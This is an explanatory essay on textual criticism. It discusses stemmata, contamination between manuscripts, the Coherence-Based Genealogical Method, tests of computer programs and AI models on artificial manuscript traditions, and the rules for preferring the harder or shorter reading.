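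The simulation included no editors, so loss alone can make two-branched stemmata the most common kind. Camps and colleagues overstate this result when they say it solves Bédier's paradox. Even at 64%, about 70 of Bédier's 110 stemmata should have had two branches, but he found 105. His collection may have been unusual, since the later counts compiled in *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) range from 70 to 83%. But *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (Jurczak, 2026) reports nearly the same proportion as Bédier's in two series of the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a German collection of late antique and medieval texts. Of 94 stemmata with an explicit division at the top, 90 had two branches. An earlier model of copying and loss by the Hebraist Michael Weitzman predicts 71% for Latin texts, or about 67 of the 94. However, three editors drew 70 of the 94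 stemmata, so the count may reflect their habits.

Sorting manuscripts by shared readings can also turn three branches into two without any bias on the editor's part. Suppose three scribes copy the same manuscript independently and only the third changes a certain word. The first two copies agree against the third, and a program that counts agreements may group them as a family. No true family conflicts with this false one, so the program has no evidence against it. Jurczak shows that such an agreement becomes more likely as the text gets longer. A program that always keeps the best-supported tree will therefore tend to turn three true branches into two.

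Even if lost manuscripts accounted for every two-branched stemma, editors would still have no third branch to settle disagreements between the two. The simulations also suggest that even a perfect stemma would lead back only to the archetype, which in the best-fitting runs was typically two generations of copying below the author's original.

### Which branches the evidence supports

Editors who draw a stemma usually print a record of variant readings at the foot of each page. Jurczak used these records to check whether the editors' own evidence supported the division at the top of their stemmata. Fourteen texts in the *Monumenta* had enough evidence for the test. For each, a program found the best-supported set of groupings of manuscripts that could all belong to one tree, then repeated the search 200 times on random resamples of the places where the manuscripts differ. A grouping counted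 as stable if it appeared in at least 90% of the repeats.

| The apparatus | Texts |
|---|---|
| supports every branch at the top that has more than one manuscript | 4 |
| contradicts at least one branch, because a stable grouping cuts across it | 4 |
| does neither | 6 |

The four successes are less impressive than they look, because each of those family trees separates one manuscript from all the rest, so only one branch needed support.

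The lower branches were much more reliable. In five other editions from the same collection, most of the close families that the editors had identified were recovered from the apparatus in at least 95% of the repeats. Bédier described this pattern of secure groups of close relatives with doubtful links between the groups.

Theodor Mommsen's 1882 edition of Jordanes's *Getica*, a history of the Goths, is one of those five and contains a doubtful link. Mommsen sorted the manuscripts into three groups and derived the first two from a common ancestor. But his apparatus has only two places where those two groups agree against the third, and 167 where the second and third agree against the first. A later editor, working with a manuscript that Mommsen hadn't known, dropped the common ancestor.

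A division of the manuscripts may be correct even if the apparatus doesn't support it, because editors may have relied on evidence that an apparatus of readings leaves out. Friedrich Leo, for example, grouped two manuscripts of Sidonius's letters because they had the same gaps and put the letters in the same order.

Editors can avoid some of the circularity by grouping manuscripts before deciding which readings are errors. Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk editing the Latin Bible, proposed this in the 1920s. He compared manuscripts by all their variants, which gives a tree with no top, and only then asked where the archetype belonged. In Jurczak's analysis of the *Lai de l'Ombre*, the shared readings are enough to firmly group A with B, C with G, and D with E, and to place F next to D and E. Paris's scheme doesn't fit because it pairs D with F, which share 13 departures from Bédier's printed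 text, while D and E share 41.

The same tree can still connect to the archetype in several ways. The last column below gives the number of shared departures from Bédier's text that fit each arrangement.

| Branches at the top | Whose arrangement | Departures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CDEFG | Neither Bédier's nor Quentin's | 276 |
| ABCG and DEF | Bédier, 1890 | 258 |
| AB, CG and DEF | Close to Quentin's | 255 |

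The first arrangement seems to win when errors are counted against the text Bédier printed, which is that of manuscript A. Wherever A and B agree with that text and the other five manuscripts agree on something else, the five are counted as sharing an error. If the majority reading is the standard instead, the three arrangements tie. Choosing A as the best manuscript had therefore already decided which arrangement would come out ahead.

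### Copies with a known family tree

Nobody can look up the true tree for real manuscripts, so researchers created artificial manuscript traditions. They had volunteers copy a text by hand, then copy one another's copies, and recorded who copied what. One tradition used an English translation of the medieval German romance *Parzival*, and another used a French text known as *Notre Besoin*. A larger one, Heinrichi, used a text in Finnish.

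The University of Helsinki (2006) opened a public contest to reconstruct trees from such data, and two of its organisers, Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä, published the comparison in 2009. Merivuori and Roos report in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* that the Heinrichi data had 67 copies, but contestants received only 37, many with passages deleted to imitate damage. A few copyists had used more than one source.

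The score was based on comparing manuscripts three at a time to see whether a tree correctly placed the first fewer links from the second or from the third. In the stemma of Seneca's satire on Claudius, V is two links from L and three from S, so a tree that put V closer to S would get that comparison wrong. A perfect tree scores 100% and a random one about 50%. The best result on Heinrichi was 76%, roughly halfway between the two.

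One program, CompLearn, did well on simpler traditions but scored only 53% on Heinrichi. It rates two texts as similar if having one lets a computer compress the other much further. Merivuori and Roos found that it was grouping damaged copies as close relatives because they lacked the same passages. When they filled each gap with words drawn at random from the same place in other copies, the score rose to 61%. The same error could arise in any comparison where some sources leave questions unanswered.

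Jurczak reran the main methods on Heinrichi in 2026. The scores below use a different scale from the 2009 summary, so they can't be compared with the 76%.

| Method | Score on Heinrichi |
|---|---|
| Neighbour joining, which repeatedly pairs the most similar texts | 67.9 |
| Automatic weighting of likely indicative errors | 68.6 |
| Jurczak's method, the best-supported set of compatible families | 79.1–82.3 |
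| Parsimony, the tree that needs the fewest changes | 81.7 |
| RHM, a compression method designed for manuscripts | 77.8–83.1 |
| Semstem, also designed for manuscripts | 81.1–83.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a general AI model from Anthropic | 83.3 (average of three runs) |

The better methods differ by only a few points. Jurczak's method and parsimony also make largely the same mistakes because they use the same evidence, so their agreement only weakly confirms that a branch is right.

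Claude Fable 5.2 matched the specialised programs, but fourteen other AI models did not. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight of the models had cited for their groupings. Only 63% were true of every manuscript named, and only 41% were readings that no manuscript outside the group shared. The model with the best trees mostly cited evidence that didn't distinguish its groups from other manuscripts, so an editor could not have defended its trees with the reasons it gave.

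These experiments tested computer programs rather than editors applying Maas's rules. The volunteers also had an easier task than medieval scribes, who often copied texts in an older form of the language and sometimes rewrote them on purpose.

### Programs against an editor's judgement

In *On the Usability of Available Digital Tools for Reconstructive Textual Editing*, Roelli tried several programs on two real Latin texts. One was the *Liber Aurelii*, a late antique work on acute illnesses that he had already edited by hand using significant errors (also called indicative errors). He therefore compared the programs' results with his own stemma, which could be wrong.

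The most successful program looked for variants that behaved like significant errors. If two errors each happened only once, and nobody corrected them or mixed sources, then at least one of four combinations (both errors, only the first, only the second, neither) should be missing from the manuscripts. The program gave more weight to variants that passed this test with many others. It found all the pairs of very similar manuscripts but put an abridged version in the wrong part of the tree. Short texts have fewer chances to differ from the others, so programs tend to pull them towards the centre of the tree.

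The tree improved somewhat when Roelli gave the program a list of errors he had picked by hand. He didn't count this as a success, because the program was then finding what he had put there.

Software was more useful for the *Centiloquium*, a collection of a hundred astrological sayings that Plato of Tivoli translated from Arabic in 1136. The text survives in 101 manuscripts, and Roelli used samples from forty. The programs correctly separated the two main versions and found most of the known subgroups in one of them, though Roelli had to remove the most obviously mixed manuscripts to get clear groups. The automatic search for significant errors had uneven results. Several of the twenty highest-scoring words were among the best that the text's editor, Emanuele Rovati, had found by hand. But the top two were poor evidence, because they differed from the alternatives by only a letter or so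 and a scribe could easily have changed them back.

The software couldn't find the archetype's place in the tree in either case. Most programs start from the distance between texts, which is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it can't show which text came first. Biologists get around this by adding a distant relative, such as a shrew in a family tree of primates, but texts seldom have one.

The editor therefore has to decide which readings are original, sometimes on very little evidence. Thegan's life of the emperor Louis the Pious contains two passages that appear in only three manuscripts, W, P and T. In his 1995 edition, Tremp judged that Thegan wrote them. On that view, the other manuscripts descend from a copy that left them out, and W, P and T needn't be closely related. If a later scribe added the passages, W, P and T form a family, and the archetype belongs somewhere else in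 the tree.

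## What did philologists do when a copy mixed several sources?

A stemma gives each manuscript one parent, but a scribe could use several copies of a work, much as developers may train one AI model on the outputs of several others. Philologists call the mixing of readings from different lines of descent "contamination", though the people responsible were usually trying to repair the text. A scribe who found nonsense in his exemplar, the manuscript he was copying, might look for a second copy to correct it.

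Maas doubted that many scribes copied from two manuscripts at once, taking some words from one and some from the other, because it would have been exhausting. Michael Holmes agrees in a chapter of Wachtel and Holmes's *The Textual History of the Greek New Testament* (2011), and thinks that mixing usually resulted from correction. A scribe copied one manuscript, and then he or a later reader checked the copy against another and wrote in the readings that seemed better.

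P66, a papyrus of John's Gospel from about AD 200, combines text from two sources. More than a hundred of its corrections, nearly a quarter of the total, come from a manuscript other than the one the scribe first copied. Scholars can still tell the corrections from the original writing, but anyone who copied the papyrus would have put the corrected words straight into the text, leaving no sign on the new page that it had two sources.

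### Changing exemplars and mixing readings

In 1961, the Italian philologist Cesare Segre distinguished two kinds of contamination. In contamination of exemplars, the scribe copies one part of a work from one manuscript and the next part from another. In contamination of readings, the scribe mixes the two sources word by word throughout.

A change of exemplar is the easier kind of mixture to deal with. In Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Greek Bible, John's Gospel follows one known form of the text as far as 8:38 and a different one after that, so editors treat the manuscript as two witnesses. Sometimes the join is visible. Tuomas Heikkilä, in Roelli's handbook, describes a fifteenth-century copy of the life and miracles of Saint Symeon of Trier in which a gathering of leaves ends, the handwriting changes, and the last sentence before the break is a statement that the Life is over.

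When a scribe switched sources without leaving a visible join, an editor can draw a separate family tree of the manuscripts for each stretch of text and look for a manuscript whose position changes between trees. Another test, borrowed from molecular biology, compares two manuscripts and finds the point where the number of differences between them changes most sharply. In two copies of a section of the Sanskrit epic *Mahabharata*, the test placed the most likely switch of source at character 3,735.

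Word-by-word mixing leaves no single point where the text switches sources. Elisabetta Tonello and Paolo Trovato estimated that about 14% of the manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* switch sources partway through, and that about 19% are mixed in one way or the other. Heikkilä believes word-by-word mixing is the more typical kind, but it adds only about five percentage points to the total, so much of it has probably escaped notice.

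### The copy with no errors

Chiesa, in Roelli's handbook, describes a case with four surviving manuscripts. A comes directly from the original. B and C descend from a lost manuscript, α. The scribe of D used both A and B.

```
        O        the original (lost)
       / \
      A   α      α is lost
      |  / \
      | B   C
      |/
      D          drew on both A and B
```

An invented example shows how misleading D can be. Suppose A has 100 errors, while B and C each inherited the lost α's 60 errors and added 40 of their own. No two scribes made the same error independently. D's scribe added no errors, but he had to choose between A and B wherever they differed. The table shows how many errors each group of manuscripts would share if he chose at random, and if he always chose correctly.

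| Manuscripts with the error | Scribe of D chooses at random | Scribe of D always chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 50 | 0 |
| B, C and D | 30 | 0 |
| B and D | 20 | 0 |
| B and C | 30 | 60 |
| A alone | 50 | 100 |
| B alone | 20 | 40 |
| C alone | 40 | 40 |

If the scribe chose at random, the evidence is contradictory. D shares 50 errors with A alone and 20 with B alone, and no tree can place D in both families, so the editor at least knows that something is wrong.

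If the copyist of D always chose the correct reading, the contradiction disappears. D has no errors, and each of the other manuscripts has at least 100. By Maas's test for derived copies, A, B and C may all descend from D. Chiesa warns that an editor might therefore put D at the top of the tree and discard its actual sources as worthless.

This mistake would do no harm if the scribe were always right, because his text would be perfect. But suppose he was right nine times in ten. A and B differ at 200 places, so D would have about 20 errors. D would still look far better than any other manuscript, and an editor who trusted it would print all 20 errors.

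The editor might instead mistake D for an independent third branch. D agrees with either A or B at each of the 200 places, so there would always be a majority and the recension would seem closed. But D's scribe would have decided every majority by choosing between the two readings. Although D looks the cleanest of the four, it is the only one that adds no evidence of its own about what the author wrote.

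### Maas's verdict

Maas wrote in 1937 that there was no remedy yet for contamination. Heikkilä points out that Maas left out the "yet" in the last edition of *Textkritik*, in 1957.

Contamination undermines both uses of indicative errors. Manuscripts that share a conjunctive error no longer have to share a source, because one of them may have acquired the error through a correction. A separative error no longer rules out descent, because a scribe with a second manuscript could remove it without guessing.

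An editor can even get the direction of descent backwards. In an example by the British classicist Martin West, which Holmes also uses, a scribe copies manuscript F from B and corrects it against A, which is later lost. F then lacks some of the errors that B shares with its relatives, so F looks like an independent witness and B looks like a mixture of F and the others. The editor discards B, which was F's main source, and treats the readings found only in F as evidence from a separate branch. Some of them are, because they came from A, but others are the scribe's own mistakes.

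Heikkilä reports that in the 2009 comparison, which used three artificial traditions, every program did best on the one without mixing, even though 24% of its copies were missing, and worst on Heinrichi, the most mixed. Heikkilä concludes that mixing matters more than anything else, but this isn't established, because the three traditions also differed in other ways.

The errors were often local. For *Notre Besoin*, the two best programs recovered the general shape of the tree and misplaced only the one mixed copy. For Heinrichi, they placed all four mixed copies among the right relatives, though a tree can show only one source for each copy.

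### Following the larger number

Jacques Froger proposed a rule in 1968 for manuscripts that seem to belong to two families at once. The editor counts the agreements that support each grouping, accepts the grouping with more agreements as normal and treats the other as an anomaly. If 15 agreements link manuscript D to A and one links it to B, the probability in favour of A is 15/16, or 94%. Trovato, in Roelli's handbook, recommends the rule for finding a mixed manuscript's main source.

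The 94% is the share of agreements that point to A, not the probability that D's scribe copied A. That probability depends on what kind of agreements they are. Fifteen indicative errors would make copying nearly certain, but fifteen trivial slips might show very little. The remaining agreement isn't necessarily misleading, because D may have taken that reading from B.

The rule can also pick the wrong source, and it performs worse the more thoroughly a copy was corrected. Suppose a scribe copies D from A, which has 16 errors. A reader then corrects D against B, removing 15 of those errors but introducing three of B's. D now shares one error with A and three with B, so Froger's rule gives B a 75% chance of being the main source.

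Some features are more reliable evidence of where a manuscript came from because correctors rarely transferred them. Heikkilä notes that gaps in the text normally pass from an exemplar to its copy and very seldom by correction. A reader who finds extra words in a second manuscript will add them to his own, but he has little reason to cross out words that the second manuscript lacks. A few shared gaps may therefore be better evidence than dozens of shared words. Spelling and dialect also tend to follow the main exemplar.

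### Distant copies and late copies

Pasquali took another remedy from linguistics. Old words and sounds often survive longest at the edges of a language's territory, because new ones spread outwards from the centre and don't always get that far. He argued that the same thing happened with texts. A much-read work developed a standard version, which spread from the cultural centres. If manuscripts from two regions far from the centre and from each other agree on a reading, there is a presumption that it is genuine.

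When manuscripts from opposite ends of Europe share a reading, mixing is a poor explanation, because their scribes were unlikely to have consulted each other's books. The reading is probably old, but it may still be wrong, since copies in both regions could have preserved an error from the archetype. Books also travelled, and two distant manuscripts may descend from exemplars that left the same library. Where a manuscript was written is therefore only a rough guide to which other copies its scribe could have seen.

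Pasquali also refused to dismiss manuscripts for being late, a principle known as *recentiores non deteriores* ("later, not worse"). Contamination strengthens the case for late manuscripts, because a reader may have corrected one against an old copy that is now lost.

Sebastiano Timpanaro called this extra-stemmatic contamination. It can be recognised when a manuscript clearly belongs to a known family but has correct readings that no other surviving witness has and no medieval scribe could have guessed. Maas's rule of discarding derived copies could therefore discard the last trace of a lost branch. The weak point is judging what a clever reader could have guessed, as it is in Lachmann's argument about the Italian manuscripts of Lucretius.

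### A tree for every passage

The Greek New Testament is one of the most mixed textual traditions. Holmes believes every surviving manuscript of it shows the effects of mixing. He thinks Maas was wrong to say mixing has no remedy, because editors don't have to begin with a family tree of manuscripts. They can work out which reading gave rise to the others at each place where the manuscripts differ, and accept that the oldest reading may turn up in any manuscript.

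Sometimes this doesn't establish the original wording. In Matthew 15:30 the crowds bring Jesus the lame, the blind, the crippled and the mute, and the manuscripts list these four groups in eight different orders. Holmes sees no decisive evidence for any of them. An editor who settles thousands of places one at a time may also make decisions that don't fit together.

Gerd Mink, of the Institute for New Testament Textual Research in Münster, devised the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method to show what all those decisions imply together. His chapter in Wachtel and Holmes explains it using the Catholic Letters, seven short books of the New Testament in which the institute recorded 3,046 places where manuscripts differ.

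The method first calculates how often each pair of manuscripts agrees, counting every variant, trivial or not. An average pair agrees at 87.6% of places, so 90% agreement is only slightly above average. These percentages help to detect polygenesis. If the manuscripts that share a reading also agree closely elsewhere, the reading probably arose once. If they agree much less elsewhere, several scribes may have introduced it independently.

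Next, the editors draw a local stemma for each place, a small tree that shows which reading came from which. They use the ordinary arguments of textual criticism and leave doubtful cases open. A computer can then count how often each manuscript in a pair has the earlier reading. Here are the results for manuscripts 025 and 1739.

| Comparison of 025 and 1739 | Places |
|---|---|
| Same reading | 2,381 |
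| 1739 has the earlier reading | 126 |
| 025 has the earlier reading | 93 |
| Neither reading comes directly from the other | 18 |
| Editors left the question open | 63 |

In an unmixed tradition, a copy would have an earlier reading than its ancestor only by luck or a good guess. Here 1739 and 025 each have the earlier reading at many places, which Mink regards as typical of contamination. He says text flows in both directions, but mainly from the manuscript with more of the earlier readings. That manuscript is 1739, so it is a "potential ancestor" of 025. The term applies to the texts, not the physical books, so a younger manuscript's text can be a potential ancestor of an older manuscript's text.

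The direction of flow depends on a fairly small margin. It would run the other way if the editors reversed 17 of the 219 decisions, or if they settled 49 of the 63 open cases in favour of 025. The two counts are equal between 025 and manuscript 468, so a single changed decision would make one a potential ancestor of the other.

A conference paper, *On the Weighing and Counting of Variants*, questions whether a bare majority is enough and raises the issue of statistical significance. If each of the 219 decisions were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 126 to 93 would occur about 3% of the time. That might be acceptable for one pair, but the 123 manuscripts in Mink's main comparison form 7,503 pairs.

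For each text, the editors look for the smallest group of potential ancestors that can account for all its readings. A group accounts for a reading if one of its members has either the same reading or an earlier one that could have given rise to it. The method allows for contamination by letting a text have several ancestors.

Mink gives an example from James 2:23, where most manuscripts call Abraham God's friend and some call him God's servant. Manuscript 614 has "servant". Its closest potential ancestor, 1292, has "friend", but the next closest, 1611, has "servant". Elsewhere 614 agrees with 1292 against 1611 at 58 places, so Mink concludes that 614 combines the texts of both. The scribe of 614 need not have seen either manuscript, since the mixing may have happened in lost copies.

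This conclusion assumes that a scribe who departed from his main exemplar usually took the new reading from another manuscript rather than inventing it. That is reasonable for a text copied so often, but it biases the method toward finding borrowing, even where there was none.

### The critics and the replies

In *A bias at the heart of the coherence-based genealogical method (CBGM)*, Carlson (2020) tested the method on an invented tradition and concluded that its rule for identifying potential ancestors is biased against certain kinds of witness. In that tradition, manuscripts C, D and E share four errors, and D and E share a fifth, so C's line split off first. C also has six errors of its own, D has four and E has two.

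C and E differ at nine places. E has the earlier reading at six of them and C at three, so E counts as a potential ancestor of C, even though C's line branched off earlier and nobody copied C from E. C has fewer of the earlier readings because its own scribes were careless. Carlson argues that the same thing happens to Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Alexandrinus, two of the oldest Greek Bibles, in the First Letter of John, and that the comparison therefore favors manuscript 1739 over them.

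In *Remarks on Carlson, “A Bias at the Heart of the CBGM”*, Mink replies that Carlson stopped too soon, before editors choose among the potential ancestors. He also shows that the invented readings fit a different stemma, in which C and D each drew on both E and the original text. This stemma is simpler because it doesn't need the two lost manuscripts in Carlson's.

The defence is awkward because no copy in Carlson's invented history mixed sources. It is also doubtful that doing without lost manuscripts is a virtue when most of the tradition's early manuscripts are lost. Mink accepts that the readings alone can't show whether one line split or two lines mixed. He says the final stemma arranges the data according to fixed rules and doesn't directly show the history of copying. Readers therefore shouldn't take its arrows as a record of who copied from whom.

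Mink adds that editors, not the algorithm, make the decisions. But Carlson complained that the figures had probably made one variant in 1 John 1:7, the omission of a small connecting word, look more credible than it is. Biased figures can still mislead the editors who make the final decision.

David Pastorelli raised a different objection in 2022. He argued that the percentages of agreement favour the Byzantine text, the form found in the great majority of medieval Greek manuscripts. The Münster institute's reply, *Selective Reading and Unsubstantiated Criticism*, accuses him of ignoring the later stages of the method and insists that the editors' judgement of each variant matters at least as much as the calculations.

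Pastorelli has a point about the percentages. Mink himself observes that when very many manuscripts share a reading, they are usually close to one another elsewhere too. So a Byzantine reading will seldom look as if scribes arrived at it independently, while a reading in a few scattered manuscripts often will. But this shows only that the Byzantine reading probably arose once. An error that one scribe made and a thousand others copied would look the same, so the bias does harm only if editors treat closeness between manuscripts as a sign that a reading is original.

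The dispute matters because the Münster institute uses the method for the standard scholarly text of the New Testament. The institute used it to review its large edition of the Catholic Letters, and Carlson notes that it is using the same method to edit the latest Nestle-Aland, the one-volume edition that most scholars and translators use. Other editors can also try the method with Open CBGM, a free program that works on new projects and is listed in the reference article *Coherence-Based Genealogical Method (CBGM) for Brill, Textual History of the Bible*.

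A 2017 study by Peter Gurry found that the method doesn't always handle contamination. Heikkilä cites the study in disagreeing with some enthusiasts who have declared that contamination is no longer a problem. He still considers the method useful for large, mixed traditions where nobody could draw an ordinary stemma, and he has called for trials on artificial traditions.

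## When did philologists prefer the more difficult reading?

When the family tree of manuscripts supports two readings equally, or mixing between manuscripts has made the tree useless, editors have to ask which reading gave rise to the other. Their best-known rule is to prefer the harder reading, in Latin *lectio difficilior potior*. Copyists tend to replace a rare or puzzling expression with a familiar one, as probably happened when Seneca's *Fabam* became *famam*, and have much less reason to do the opposite.

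In Roelli's handbook, Marina Buzzoni gives an example from canto 14 of Dante's *Inferno*, where a damned man lies scornfully under a rain of fire. In the traditional text the rain doesn't seem to "ripen" him (*maturi*), a sarcastic image typical of Dante. Giorgio Petrocchi's edition of 1966–67 has *marturi* ("torture") instead. Torture is the more obvious effect of burning rain, so a copyist could easily have changed *maturi* to *marturi*, and some scholars think Petrocchi chose wrongly.

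### From the Talmud to Griesbach

Rabbeinu Tam, a twelfth-century French authority on the Talmud, defended odd wording in that text by arguing that it must come from the Talmud's author, since students who correct a text don't do so to make it difficult. Erasmus made a similar point in his *Annotations* on the New Testament in the early sixteenth century. When the Church Fathers mention two versions of a passage, he preferred the one that seems more absurd at first glance, because a reader without much learning or attention had probably taken offence at the absurdity and changed the text.

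Both men were describing people who altered a text because they thought it was wrong, but later scholars applied the idea to copying in general. Jean Le Clerc argued in his *Ars critica* (1697) that if one reading is obscure and the others are clear, the obscure one is probably genuine and the others are explanations of it. In 1725 Johann Albrecht Bengel, a Lutheran schoolmaster, put the rule in four Latin words, *proclivi scriptioni praestat ardua*, roughly "the hard reading is better than the easy one".

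Johann Jakob Griesbach set out fifteen rules in his 1796 edition of the Greek New Testament, which Bible Research's *Rules* gives in translation. He told editors to prefer readings that are obscure, harsh in style or unusual in wording, and to suspect any that suit monastic piety or orthodox doctrine too well. He thought obscure readings had mainly troubled scribes who knew too little Greek idiom, Hebrew idiom or history to understand them. A more general rule told editors to choose the reading from which all the others could most easily have developed.

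### Two probabilities

Suppose the manuscripts have a hard reading *a* and an easy reading *b*, and one of them is original. Before considering how scribes behave, the editor has some idea of how likely the author was to write each reading. This is the reading's prior probability. The editor then compares how likely scribes were to change *a* into *b* with how likely they were to change *b* into *a*.

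odds that *a* is original = (prior of *a* ÷ prior of *b*) × (chance of *a* becoming *b* ÷ chance of *b* becoming *a*)

The harder-reading rule is about the second ratio, so it can't settle a case where the first ratio is extreme. The numbers below are invented.

| Hard reading | Prior odds, hard to easy | Chance of hard becoming easy | Chance of easy becoming hard | Odds that the hard reading is original |
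|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word that suits the author | 1 to 4 | 10% | 0.5% | 5 to 1 |
| A phrase the author would hardly have used | 1 to 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 1 to 5 |
| A rough phrase that a careless scribe could easily produce | 1 to 4 | 10% | 5% | 1 to 2 |

An editor who prefers the more difficult reading is probably right about the rare word. The author was four times as likely to write the easy reading, but scribes were twenty times as likely to replace the hard one as to introduce it. The editor would probably be wrong to prefer a phrase that the author was a hundred times less likely to write, because the scribes' habits don't outweigh that difference.

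Nonsense is the most difficult reading, but an author is very unlikely to have written it. Martin West warned editors not to confuse a more difficult reading with a more unlikely one, and not to use the rule to defend doubtful grammar. Careless copying also weakens the rule, because a scribe who drops a word or misreads a letter often makes the text harder by accident.

Editors usually estimate a reading's prior from the author's habits, but scribes could learn those habits too. At one place in Lucan's poem on the Roman civil war, some manuscripts have *castra*, "camp", and others have *signa*, "standards". Buzzoni explains that editors usually print *castra* because Lucan often writes *castra ponere*, "to pitch camp". But a scribe who had noticed this might have replaced *signa* with *castra*. Lucan's frequent use of the phrase therefore raises both the prior of *castra* and the chance that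 a scribe introduced it.

Difficulty also depends on who was copying. Cædmon's Hymn, a short Old English poem on the creation, says that God made the world for "the children of men" in some manuscripts and for "the children of earth" in others. Many modern editors print "men", which agrees with an early Latin version by Bede and resembles biblical language. In 1946 the philologist Charles Wrenn argued that "earth" was the harder reading because a Christian scribe would naturally have replaced it with the biblical phrase.

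The rule can even favor the wrong reading. Learned scribes improved the clumsy originals of some medieval Latin works, such as the *Voyage of Saint Brendan*, so an elegant or unusual word in one copy may be a scribe's replacement for the author's plainer one. Paolo Chiesa therefore prefers to ask which reading more likely turned into the other, whether by corruption or by improvement.

### "In Isaiah the prophet"

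The Gospel of Mark begins with a quotation from scripture. Some manuscripts introduce it, in Mark 1:2, with "as it is written in Isaiah the prophet", and others with "as it is written in the prophets". The first part of the quotation, about a messenger who will prepare the way, comes mainly from Malachi. Only the next verse, about a voice crying in the wilderness, comes from Isaiah. "In the prophets" is therefore accurate, and "in Isaiah the prophet" looks like a mistake.

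A scribe who recognised Malachi's words had an obvious motive to replace Isaiah's name with a safer attribution. Ancient readers noticed the problem. Jerome, in his commentary on Matthew, reports that the pagan philosopher Porphyry asked how a quotation combining Malachi and Isaiah could be credited to Isaiah alone.

Jerome suspected that scribes had added Isaiah's name by mistake. Matthew and Luke both name Isaiah when they quote the verse about the voice in the wilderness, so a scribe who knew those Gospels might have written the name in Mark from memory.

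The prior depends on whether Mark would have credited a mixed quotation to one prophet. A Gospel writer could do this, since Matthew 27:9 credits Jeremiah with words that come mostly from Zechariah. Griesbach's rule of preferring a reading that appears false but proves true on examination also applies, because the second half of Mark's quotation does come from Isaiah.

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 30% chance that Mark wrote "Isaiah" and a 70% chance that he wrote "the prophets". If scribes had a 10% chance of removing the name and a 1% chance of adding it, the odds are about 4.3 to 1 that "Isaiah" is original. If the parallels in Matthew and Luke raised the chance of adding it to 5%, the odds would fall to about 0.9 to 1, slightly against "Isaiah". The rule gives a clear answer only if scribes seldom borrowed the name from the other Gospels.

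The manuscripts also support "Isaiah". It appears in Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus, both fourth-century Greek Bibles, and in Codex Bezae, whose text often differs widely from theirs. Codex Alexandrinus and most Byzantine manuscripts have "the prophets". Modern critical editions print "Isaiah", but they don't rely on the harder-reading rule alone.

### When the copies scatter

Sometimes the manuscripts have many different readings at one place. In 1955 Gianfranco Contini proposed that a rare or difficult word in the original often causes this, because scribes who don't understand it replace it in different ways. He called the effect diffraction, a term from physics. Paolo Trovato explains in Roelli's handbook that the difficult word may survive in one of the manuscripts or in none.

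Contini illustrated the loss of the original word with the Old French life of Saint Alexis, which Gaston Paris edited. Alexis's mother tells his wife that they should mourn together, "you for your lord" and "I for my son". Manuscripts L and P have forms of *seignor*, "lord" or "husband", which spoil the metre. A has *sire*, which is the wrong grammatical form, and S has a different phrase that doesn't fit the context. In 1872 Adolf Tobler suggested that the poet wrote *ton per*, "your spouse". This reading fits the metre, and the rare sense of *per* would explain why scribes replaced it, but no manuscript has it.

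Suppose three scribes copied the same word independently. If the word was so rare that each scribe had a 30% chance of replacing it, the probability that all three did so would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If it was an ordinary word that each had a 2% chance of replacing, the probability would be 0.0008%. All three scribes are therefore 3,375 times as likely to replace the rare word as the ordinary one.

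This is good evidence that something at that place caused trouble, but weak evidence of what it was, because a stain or hole in the archetype could have the same effect. The manuscripts of Saint Alexis also differ less than they seem to, since L, A and P all have a form of the same word for "lord". Tobler's suggestion depends heavily on the metre and grammar.

### Did scribes add or omit?

Griesbach's first rule was to prefer the shorter reading, because he thought scribes were much more likely to add text than to omit it. Bengel had said in 1734 that the shorter reading was often, if not always, authentic. According to the lexicon entry *Lectio brevior, lectio potior*, Le Clerc had already seen that this rule was less useful than preferring the more difficult reading, because scribes often lose text when their eyes skip ahead.

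*Simply Come Copying* (Farnes, 2019) quotes Edward Hobbs's sarcastic objection to both rules. With enough variants, an editor who always chose the shorter reading would end up with no text, and one who always chose the harder reading would end up with an unintelligible one. The American scholar James Royse made the more damaging complaint that Griesbach, in his rules, described how scribes behaved without citing a single manuscript reading as evidence.

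To find out what scribes did, researchers had to identify their mistakes without having the manuscripts the scribes copied from. Ernest Colwell used singular readings, which appear in only one known manuscript and are therefore probably its scribe's own changes. Head (2004) explains in *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* that Colwell examined three early New Testament papyri in the 1960s and found that their scribes worked very differently from one another.

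| Papyrus | How the scribe copied | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| P45 | By phrases and clauses | A freer, more concise text |
| P66 | By syllables, carelessly | Many nonsense readings and odd spellings |
| P75 | Letter by letter, carefully | An accurate text |

These differences also affect the harder-reading rule, because a strange reading found only in P66 is more likely to be a slip than one found only in P75.

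Royse (2008), in *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri*, extended the work to the six most extensive early papyri. In his original 1981 study he had counted 337 omissions and 130 additions. The scribes had different habits, but all six tended to shorten the text. One regularly dropped single words, while others lost longer passages when their eyes jumped between similar words.

Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, counted 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions among the singular readings of 33 chapters, using manuscripts of all periods. Omissions were more common in every chapter. Later scribes also omitted more than they added, though by a smaller margin. Royse had expected them to behave differently.

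Griesbach's defenders reply that his rule of preferring the shorter reading had exceptions. He told editors to prefer the longer reading where similar endings could have made a scribe skip text, or where the missing words were too minor for a scribe to notice their absence. Wilson objects that these supposed exceptions are the normal case, because 81% of the omissions he found were one or two words long.

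The last two columns of Wilson's figures also allow a fairer test of the rule, because they exclude omissions where similar beginnings or endings could have caused an eye-skip, and additions where the scribe wrote the same thing twice.

| Length | Omissions | Additions | Omissions without eye-skips | Additions without repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1,143 | 769 | 838 | 716 |
| Two words or more | 569 | 319 | 268 | 274 |

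Even with the obvious accidents and the shortest changes excluded, omissions and additions are almost equally common. Griesbach's exceptions therefore keep editors from following the rule where it is most misleading, but in the remaining cases the rule is no better than chance. Wilson (2026), in a book also called *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, has since examined more than ten thousand likely scribal errors. The New Testament scholar David Alan Black reports that the book confirms the tendency to omit and calls the shorter-reading rule "false".

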